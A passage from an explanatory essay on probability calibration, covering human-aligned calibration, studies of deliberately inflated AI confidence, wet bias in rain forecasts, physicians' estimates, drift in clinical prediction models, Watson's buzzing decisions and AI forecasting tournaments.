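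But he also says that even with real outcomes, ECE would rate a confidence of 0.99 better than a correct 0.51. This is wrong, because ECE compares the confidence in each bin with the average outcome. Of 100 scans with a 51% chance of cancer, about 51 will show cancer, so a confidence of 0.51 has an error near 0 and a confidence of 0.99 has an error near 0.48.

The radiologist's 70% is also a poor target when biopsies are available. A model that copies her will get a perfect SMECE even if she is overconfident. Her judgement is useful evidence until the biopsy result arrives, much as specialists' certainty factors were for MYCIN. Her judgement would be the right target for a program that predicts which scans radiologists will refer for a second opinion.

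### Calibrated advice that is hard to use

Human judgement also matters when a person combines a program's confidence with their own. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* proves that perfectly calibrated advice can prevent a sensible user from making the best decisions. The following invented example divides 400 patients into four cells of 100 and shows how many in each cell have an infection.

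| Physician's own confidence | Program gives 40% | Program gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 80 |
| High | 80 | 40 |

The program is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients it rates at 40% are infected, as are 120 of the 200 it rates at 60%. The physician's confidence is also informative, because infection is more common when that confidence is high. But when the program's rating and the physician's confidence are both high, only 40% of patients are infected, perhaps because a harmless old scar raises both.

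If treating an uninfected patient is as bad as missing an infection, the physician should treat only the two groups with 80 infections, which would be right for 320 of the 400 patients. But she would then be treating some patients while withholding treatment from others about whom she was equally confident and the program was more confident. Few people would discover such a rule. If higher confidence, whether hers or the program's, can only make her more willing to treat, the best she can do is treat everyone except the group with no infections, which is right for 300 patients.

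The paper's alignment condition rules out such reversals. Let h be the person's confidence that the outcome will occur, before seeing the advice, and b the program's. The two are perfectly aligned if

P(outcome | h, b) ≤ P(outcome | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Perfect alignment requires that the outcome never become less likely as each of the two confidences rises or stays the same. Some rule that responds to confidence in the natural direction is then the best possible rule. A weaker version permits reversals of up to α and ignores a small share of cases. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best natural rule under this version loses at most 2.5α, so a tolerance of 0.02 lowers the share of right decisions by at most 5 percentage points.

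Multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of several groups, achieves alignment if the groups are the levels of the user's own confidence. In the example, the program would first ask for the physician's confidence, then show 0% or 80% when hers is low, and 80% or 40% when hers is high. The best rule is now to treat every patient above 50%. The drawback is that the program now combines the two opinions, so the physician adds something further only if she knows more than her confidence rating conveys.

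### A card game with adjustable alignment

The 2023 paper tested the idea on existing data from four tasks. People with advice outperformed the advice alone on only one task, recognising cities from photographs, which was also the best aligned. Because there were only four tasks and they differed in many ways, the result can't establish that alignment was the cause.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. In each round, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. The participant then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. Each confidence value was used with two piles, one with a share of red cards above that value and one with a share below it by the same amount, so the AI was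 perfectly calibrated by design.

The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, they showed extra red cards when the pile's share of red cards was lower than the AI's figure, and extra black cards when it was higher. They reversed this bias in a second group and used no bias in a third.

When a participant's first guess was the worse bet, people in the two better aligned groups switched to the better one more often than people in the least aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. The least aligned group had the lowest measured expected calibration error (ECE) of the three, 0.036 compared with 0.055 and 0.090, so a lower ECE did not indicate more helpful advice.

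The theorem doesn't explain most of that difference. Following the best natural rule would have given people nearly the same accuracy in every group, but their actual accuracy varied more. A likelier explanation is that in the least aligned group, the misleading cards pulled people towards the AI's figure, so that figure seldom contradicted a bad guess. This fits the conclusion of *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) that when users don't know how good an AI is, a guaranteed benefit depends heavily on whether its errors are negatively correlated with theirs.

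In the cleanest test of alignment, a fourth group saw cards with the same bias as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's confidence using data from other participants. The better alignment helped a little. It cut the largest reversal from 20 points to 12, and people ended on the better guess about 2 points more often, whether their first guess had been good or bad, though the evidence was weak for bad first guesses.

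Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust a program. With four levels of human confidence and 13 levels of AI confidence, a user without alignment has 52 combinations to learn about. With alignment, the user needs only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that the total loss while learning can then grow more slowly. For H human levels, B AI levels and T decisions, it is, ignoring constant factors,

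without alignment: at least √(H × B × T) in the worst case

with perfect alignment: at most √(H × T × log T)

Learning algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster on the card-game data and the four earlier tasks, except for the income-prediction task. The learners were algorithms, so the result doesn't show how fast people would learn. The proof assumes that the learner always finds out the outcome, but a physician who withholds a treatment never learns whether it would have worked.

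### Deliberately uncalibrated advice

Even aligned advice doesn't help people who give it too little weight. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to compensate by exaggerating the advice's confidence. Participants answered 32 two-option questions on one of four subjects: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments or a person's income. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was in fact the average answer of earlier participants. It was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

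People changed their response only about half the time. On paintings, their accuracy rose from 64% to 76% after they received advice that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it.

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict how people respond to advice, then used it to adjust the advice's stated confidence using the Platt scaling formula. They chose the formula's two parameters to improve people's predicted final answers rather than the advice's calibration. The formula can add a constant to the log odds of the answer the advice favours, so that even weak advice is shown with fairly high confidence. If the constant is 1, an answer with 50% confidence is shown with 73%.

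They then recruited 50 Americans for each subject and randomly gave them the original or the exaggerated advice. Accuracy and confidence in the right answer improved more with the exaggerated advice on nearly all subjects. In a repeat with 50 British participants per subject, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings, 1.7 points higher on cities and 5.2 points higher overall.

Suppose, for example, that someone is 70% confident, is right 70% of the time and takes advice only if its displayed confidence exceeds their own by 10 points. If the advice is right 75% of the time, displaying 75% leaves their answer unchanged, but displaying 81% persuades them to switch. Their final confidence is then slightly too high, but their expected log loss falls from 0.61 to 0.57.

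In another test on paintings, the amount of exaggeration mattered more than its precision. After adjusting for differences in people's first responses, accuracy rose by 19 points with the original advice and by 28.5 with the exaggerated advice. It rose by 29.1 points when the advice always showed the same near-maximum confidence. These figures are rough, with only 23 to 28 people per version, but they suggest the method worked mainly by persuading people to follow advice that was better than their own judgement. The gain would probably shrink or reverse if the advisers were worse than their users.

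### Objections to shifting the numbers

An exaggerated confidence figure is false, like a forecast that overstates a small chance of rain, and it can cause harm when someone uses it for another purpose. In the hospital where a wrong answer costs four times as much as a call to a specialist, the program's answers replace a call if their displayed confidence is above 75%. If the program displays 80% for answers that are right 65% of the time, the hospital will use them without calling a specialist, and each answer will cost an average of 1.4 times as much as the call it replaced.

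Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their advice can mislead and say that the method isn't ready for practical use. They defend the principle as a nudge, since people may not grasp what a confidence of 0.7 implies. But they could have nudged people honestly by reporting the advice's true accuracy. They told participants that it was about 80% accurate, when on paintings it was right 90% of the time. The true figure might have persuaded more people to follow the advice, but the experiment didn't test this.

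Users may also adapt, but the experiment gave no feedback on individual questions and assumed that people's behaviour was fixed. Someone who learns that "90%" answers are right 75% of the time can discount the figure, which cancels the benefit. If they then apply the same discount to a well-calibrated program, they will trust it too little. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), however, considers miscalibrated AI in education, where the goal is to change the user by improving their own calibration. The distortion is easier to justify there than in a hospital because a teacher can explain it afterwards.

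*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's, which improves or worsens their calibration depending on where they start. Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time, but one is 60% confident and the other is 80% confident. An AI that displays 90% confidence will move the first towards 70% and the second further above it.

Vodrahalli and colleagues reply that a designer who knew exactly how each person uses advice could correct for that person's bias. The shift they applied was the same for everyone. Such knowledge is hard to get, and a designer who misjudged a user would add a second error to the user's own.

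Multicalibration also accounts for the user, but it keeps the displayed number a true success rate among cases in which that user feels equally sure. Its measured benefit was 2 points in the card game, compared with 5.2 points for exaggeration in the British experiment, though the tasks differed too much for a fair comparison. The true success rate is the safer choice for a hospital because physicians can still use it when the consequences of an error change.

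## Records of systems used in weather, medicine and forecasting

Weather forecasters have published probabilities of rain that were too high, but a rain gauge soon shows whether it rained. Their records can therefore be used to measure calibration in ordinary work, over far more cases than most experiments include.

### Rain forecasts since 1906

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 forecasts that he had labelled with a degree of certainty. According to Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, 98.5% of those he marked "almost certain" came true, as did 78.7% of those he marked "doubtful", a higher rate than most readers would guess from that word.

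In early studies, American forecasters tended to overstate the chance of rain. Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City did so over most of the probability range in 1,095 forecasts reported in 1951. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found the same pattern in 7,188 experimental forecasts from Montana and Seattle.

Routine forecasts were better calibrated than the experimental ones. The national weather service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965 (Murphy and Winkler, *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology*, 1984). In a sample of more than 16,800 forecasts from 1967–68 for the nearest of three periods, the stated chance of rain differed from the observed frequency by an average of 3 percentage points. For the most distant period, the difference was 5 points. Murphy thought these figures more representative than the experimental ones because the forecasters were doing their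 normal job and had more practice with probabilities.

Whether rain forecasts are well calibrated can depend on what counts as rain. In a year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether the forecasters meant to count traces of less than a hundredth of an inch as rain. Their six-hour forecasts were well calibrated if traces counted, but the probabilities were too high if they didn't.

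Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. The average skill score in their sample was about 31%, according to Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*. The skill score is

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts / Brier score of always stating the overall rate of rain)

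In a later sample, Murphy and Winkler found skill scores of 57%, 38% and 30% at the three shortest lead times in the cool half of the year, and 37%, 24% and 21% in the warm half. Lower skill doesn't have to mean worse calibration, because a forecaster can stay calibrated when rain is harder to predict by giving probabilities closer to the overall rate of rain.

### A 20% chance that meant 5.5%

Bickel and Kim checked 169,163 forecasts that The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, published for 42 American cities between November 2004 and January 2006. Its same-day forecasts of a 40% to 90% chance of rain were well calibrated. But it gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and rain followed only 5.5% of the time.

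Chance can't explain a gap that large. If the forecasts had been calibrated and independent, the rate would have fallen between 18.5% and 21.5% in 99 of 100 such records. The researchers counted only rain that fell after they collected the forecast, which may exaggerate the same-day bias if the forecast still covered the whole day. But next-day forecasts of 20% or less were also miscalibrated.

Errors in low-probability forecasts can be costly. Suppose an outdoor theatre pays $1,000 to cover its stage for a day, and rain on an uncovered stage does $10,000 of damage. Covering the stage is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 10%, so the theatre covers it whenever the forecast is 20%. If it actually rains on about 5.5% of those days, the theatre would spend $100,000 over 100 of them to avoid about $55,000 of damage.

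A common explanation for this "wet bias" is that people are more likely to criticise a forecast that leaves them in the rain without an umbrella than one that makes them carry an umbrella needlessly. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested this in 1976 for the Salt Lake City forecasters. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at The Weather Channel, acknowledged that forecasts without a wet bias would probably get the company into trouble.

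Bickel and Kim worked closely with Rose but suggest a different cause. The company's forecasters edited probabilities indirectly, by changing the description of the weather. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying figures that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% fitted a dry forecast, so a forecaster who was sure of a dry day could leave the computer's figure of 20% unchanged. This would also explain why the company so seldom gave a 10% chance in its short-range forecasts.

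In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) collected 12.8 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. The table combines the two studies' figures for April to September.

| Provider and period | Forecast for | Average stated chance | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel, 2004–06 | Same day | 26.2% | 17.6% |
| Weather Channel, 2004–06 | Next day | 26.2% | 19.8% |
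| Weather Channel, 2008–10 | Next day | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| Weather Channel, 2008–10 | Three days ahead | 19.2% | 21.8% |
| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | Next day | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | Three days ahead | 15.8% | 21.9% |

The National Weather Service's rain forecasts were too low on average, whereas they should have been too high if complaints pushed every public forecaster towards rain. Display probably explains part of this bias, because the service didn't show chances of 0% and seldom showed 10%, and the researchers counted a blank as 0%. By then, The Weather Channel's own average bias was also small or reversed at most lead times. The later study left out same-day forecasts, so it can't show whether the worst error had gone. In California and Nevada, rain followed 16% of the company's 20% forecasts, according to the companion table *TWC West* (2011).

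The wet bias in 2004–06 is well established, but its cause isn't. Complaints may have made the company less eager to fix a fault that its editing tool had produced. The company did adjust at least one number with readers in mind. It avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed people would take them to mean that it didn't know, although 50% is a strong warning where rain falls on about a fifth of days.

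### Physicians' estimates of pneumonia

*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) reports a study in which physicians at an outpatient clinic estimated how likely their patients were to have pneumonia. The physicians' estimates were too high, but the physicians responded to differences in how informative each symptom was and appeared to use the background rate of pneumonia correctly. Their main fault seems to have been the overall level of their estimates, which recalibration can often correct.

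Later studies found similar overestimates. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* gave practitioners a written case of a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a cough and shortness of breath. Their median estimate of the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray was 95%, while the published evidence supported 46% to 65%. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 physicians estimated the chance of breast cancer before any test. Their median estimate was 10%, while the evidence supported 0.2%.

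Physicians' errors also differ in seriousness. Missing a pneumonia can be much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so physicians might state a high probability to justify a cautious decision. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* (2008) studied physicians' predictions of patients' survival and separated what they believed from how bad they considered each kind of error. The physicians did weigh the errors unequally, but their beliefs were also badly calibrated.

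### Feedback, repetition and stable conditions

Researchers often attribute weather forecasters' good calibration to quick feedback, many similar cases and stable conditions. Medicine tends to lack all three, so comparing the two professions can't show which of these factors matters.

Experiments on whether feedback improves calibration have given mixed results. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, with or without feedback, and then ten more without it. Confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy among interns who had received no feedback, 12% among those who had learned whether they were right, and 19% among those who had also learned why. These differences might reflect better diagnosis as much as better judgement of their own confidence. On harder cases, *Improving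 medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* found that showing residents the correct diagnosis didn't improve their calibration and made them more underconfident when they were right.

Physicians can also correct a wrong background rate when shown the figures. In *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan*, 25 intensive-care physicians overestimated how common one type of pneumonia was among patients with weakened immune systems. Their median overestimate fell from 16 percentage points before they saw the data to 2 points afterwards. Specialists in the disease had initially made the same error as the others.

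Feedback improves calibration only if someone tallies the outcomes and changes the forecasts. Kadane and Lichtenstein showed that a coherent forecaster who learns every outcome always expects to be calibrated. The Weather Channel had a new outcome every day, yet events it gave a 20% chance happened only 5.5% of the time. Its forecasts for seven to nine days ahead, which human forecasters rarely edited, were also miscalibrated, although their outcomes were known within nine days.

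Repeated practice with the particular kind of estimate seems to matter for calibration. Murphy and Winkler asked two forecasters to give the probability that the next day's high would fall within an interval around their best guess. Across 241 such estimates, the forecasters were overconfident throughout the range. They predicted temperatures for a living but had little practice attaching probabilities to intervals. A physician who sees 500 women, each with a 0.2% chance of breast cancer, will see one case on average, too few to learn the rate from experience.

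These studies support practice and tallied outcomes as a reasonable explanation for part of the difference. They don't isolate the effect of stable conditions, but medical prediction models offer some evidence on it, because a fixed formula can lose calibration only if something around it changes.

### How clinical models lose calibration

A clinical prediction model calculates a patient's risk from facts such as age and test results. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, quickly became outdated as patients' outcomes improved. This loss of calibration over time, called calibration drift, can also happen when hospitals change how they measure the inputs.

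Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, built seven models from admissions to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but overstated the risk. The overstatement grew over time for the regression models and stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem, because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients.

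*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a newer review, seems to point the other way. It cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later periods, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. But a model that doubled every patient's true odds would also have a slope of 1, so the slope can't be used alone to detect the kind of overstatement that Davis and colleagues found. Neither result establishes that one type of model resists drift in general.

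### Detecting drift and choosing a repair

To detect drift, a hospital has to store each prediction with its date, add the outcome when it becomes known, and compare the two over a moving window of recent patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system that did this for COVID-19 patients in New York, using a window of 2,000 patients that moved forward 500 at a time. The system updated the model when miscalibration passed a set threshold. The updated models stayed well calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic and always outperformed the original versions.

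A larger window makes small real changes in the death rate easier to see, but it takes longer to fill. If 10% of patients die, chance alone will usually put the observed rate between 8.7% and 11.3% in a window of 2,000 patients, and between 7.4% and 12.6% in a window of 500. For a model of 28-day survival, each outcome is known only after another four weeks.

Next, the hospital looks at the pattern of the errors. Suppose that 5.3% of patients with a stated risk of 10% now die, and 82% of those with a stated risk of 90%. The odds of death have halved in both groups, from 1/9 to 1/18 and from 9 to 4.5. Lowering the intercept by 0.69 reduces every patient's log odds by that amount, which corrects both predictions.

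If the death rates were 25% and 75% instead, the odds would move from 1/9 to 1/3 and from 9 to 3. The stated risks would then be too extreme in both directions, so changing the intercept alone couldn't correct them, but changing the slope to 0.5 would. In general, the hospital fits the intercept and slope together, as in Platt scaling.

A new treatment can cause an error that neither adjustment repairs. Suppose 10% of the patients with a stated risk of 10% still die, but the rate is 2% among those who receive a new drug and 18% among the rest. The average is right, and any correction based on the stated risk would change the estimate equally for both groups. The hospital would find the error only by checking the groups separately, and to fix it, the hospital has to add the drug to the model and refit it.

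*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends the same order, beginning with the intercept and slope and moving to partial or full retraining if needed. The main reason to begin with the intercept and slope is that a refit estimates many more parameters. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that refitting on new data alone risks overfitting, because the new set is often smaller and the old data go unused. A hospital should test any repaired model on patients who arrive after the repair.

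Many hospitals couldn't begin this process with the published evidence on their models. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* cites an earlier review that found that studies of machine-learning models for kidney injury seldom reported calibration. It also suggests that local recalibration helps a model work in a new hospital more than a complex design does.

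### Watson's decision to buzz

IBM built Watson to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants race to press a buzzer and lose money for a wrong answer. Watson beat two champions in 2011. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how it generated many candidate answers to each clue and used more than 50 scoring components to weigh the evidence for each candidate. One component might check whether a candidate was the right type of answer, and another whether its dates fitted the clue.

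Watson learned how to combine these scores from old clues with known answers. Its developers labelled each candidate 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, then fitted logistic regression:

ln(odds that a candidate is right) = b₀ + b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂ + …

Watson gave a large positive weight to a score that had often accompanied right answers. For a new clue, it used the weights to calculate a probability for each candidate answer, and took the best candidate's probability as its confidence. Unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, these numbers came from recorded successes and failures.

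In Jeopardy!, a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one wins, so answering is normally worthwhile when confidence is above 50%. The best threshold also depends on the state of the game, and Watson adjusted it near the end. If a player leads by $1,500 with one $1,000 clue left in a game that ends there, staying silent guarantees a win. A wrong answer cuts the lead to $500 and lets an opponent win by answering correctly, so the player has no reason to buzz even at 90% confidence, which would normally justify answering earlier in the game.

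Good Jeopardy! players need to know which clues to leave unanswered. Ferrucci and colleagues found that winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and were right on 85% to 95% of those. In a test, IBM's earlier question-answering system was right on 13% of all clues, but on 47% of the 5% in which it was most confident. These figures measure discrimination. Calibration determines whether a 50% confidence threshold for answering is in the right place, and two televised games contain too few clues to test calibration.

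### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments ask about events that haven't happened yet, so no entrant can have learned the answers in training. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup that September, the first time any AI had won this contest, which is open to people and machines. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) calls this a statistical tie. A year earlier the professionals had led by about 20 points.

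Metaculus usually compares forecasters by multiplying the difference in their log scores by 100. A 20-point lead therefore means the professionals gave about 22% more probability, as a geometric average, to what happened, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more. The bots have nearly closed a substantial gap in overall score.

A forecaster with a better Brier or log score isn't necessarily better calibrated, because both scores also reward resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. A tournament can therefore rightly rank an overconfident forecaster above a calibrated one if the overconfident forecaster's predictions carry enough extra information.

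Team scores also obscure the calibration of individual members, because averaging forecasts that rest on different evidence tends to pull them towards the middle. A team can therefore be underconfident even when each member is calibrated. Single systems can be underconfident too. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur and colleagues (2025) added a statistical correction because their language models tended to give probabilities too close to 50%.

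Tournaments also provide far fewer forecasts to check than weather forecasting does. If 300 questions are spread evenly over ten confidence levels, each level has only 30, so a calibrated forecaster's success rate at the 70% level will often be 8 points too high or too low by chance. The 2026 results are good evidence that the best AI forecasters now match professionals overall, but it will take several tournaments' worth of questions to tell whether events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

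### Missing outcomes and forecasts that change them

Field records show influences on public forecasts that an experimenter testing how well people forecast rain would be unlikely to think of, such as The Weather Channel's editing tool and the National Weather Service's blank forecasts. They also show how calibration changes over years as hospitals improve and the mix of patients shifts, which most experiments can't show because they last an hour.

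These records are less reliable when someone's judgement determines which outcomes enter them. Bickel and colleagues were missing about 5% of their possible forecasts, mostly because weather stations were under maintenance or failed quality checks, which probably had little to do with the forecast. In medicine, the gaps depend on what the physician expects. Christensen-Szalanski reports in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that physicians ordered X-rays more often for patients they thought were more likely to have pneumonia.

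Suppose a physician gives 100 patients a 20% chance of pneumonia, and 20 of them have it. She orders X-rays for the 40 who look most ill, and 16 of them have pneumonia. The recorded rate is 40%, so she looks underconfident by 20 points even though she is calibrated. To measure her calibration, a researcher would need to X-ray everyone, or at least a random sample of the rest. Watson's developers did not have this problem, because *Jeopardy!* clues have known answers whether or not anyone buzzes.

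A hospital's forecast is meant to change what happens, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* points out that using a prediction model can degrade the model's performance, because its use changes the mix of patients and how their characteristics relate to their outcomes.

A hospital program might correctly give each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a dangerous infection and alert the staff whenever the risk is above 30%. If prompt treatment prevents half the infections, only 20 patients fall ill, and the record makes the program look overconfident by 20 points. If the hospital then recalibrates it to give such patients a 20% risk, the alerts stop, the staff no longer treat these patients early, and 40 of the next 100 fall ill.

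The program's original 40% was the risk without early treatment, and 20% was the risk with it. To avoid the mistake, the hospital has to decide which risk the program should predict and record who received treatment because of an alert. Still, the untreated risk is difficult to estimate once nearly every high-risk patient gets treated. Withholding alerts at random would let the hospital estimate it, but few hospitals could justify that for a dangerous infection.
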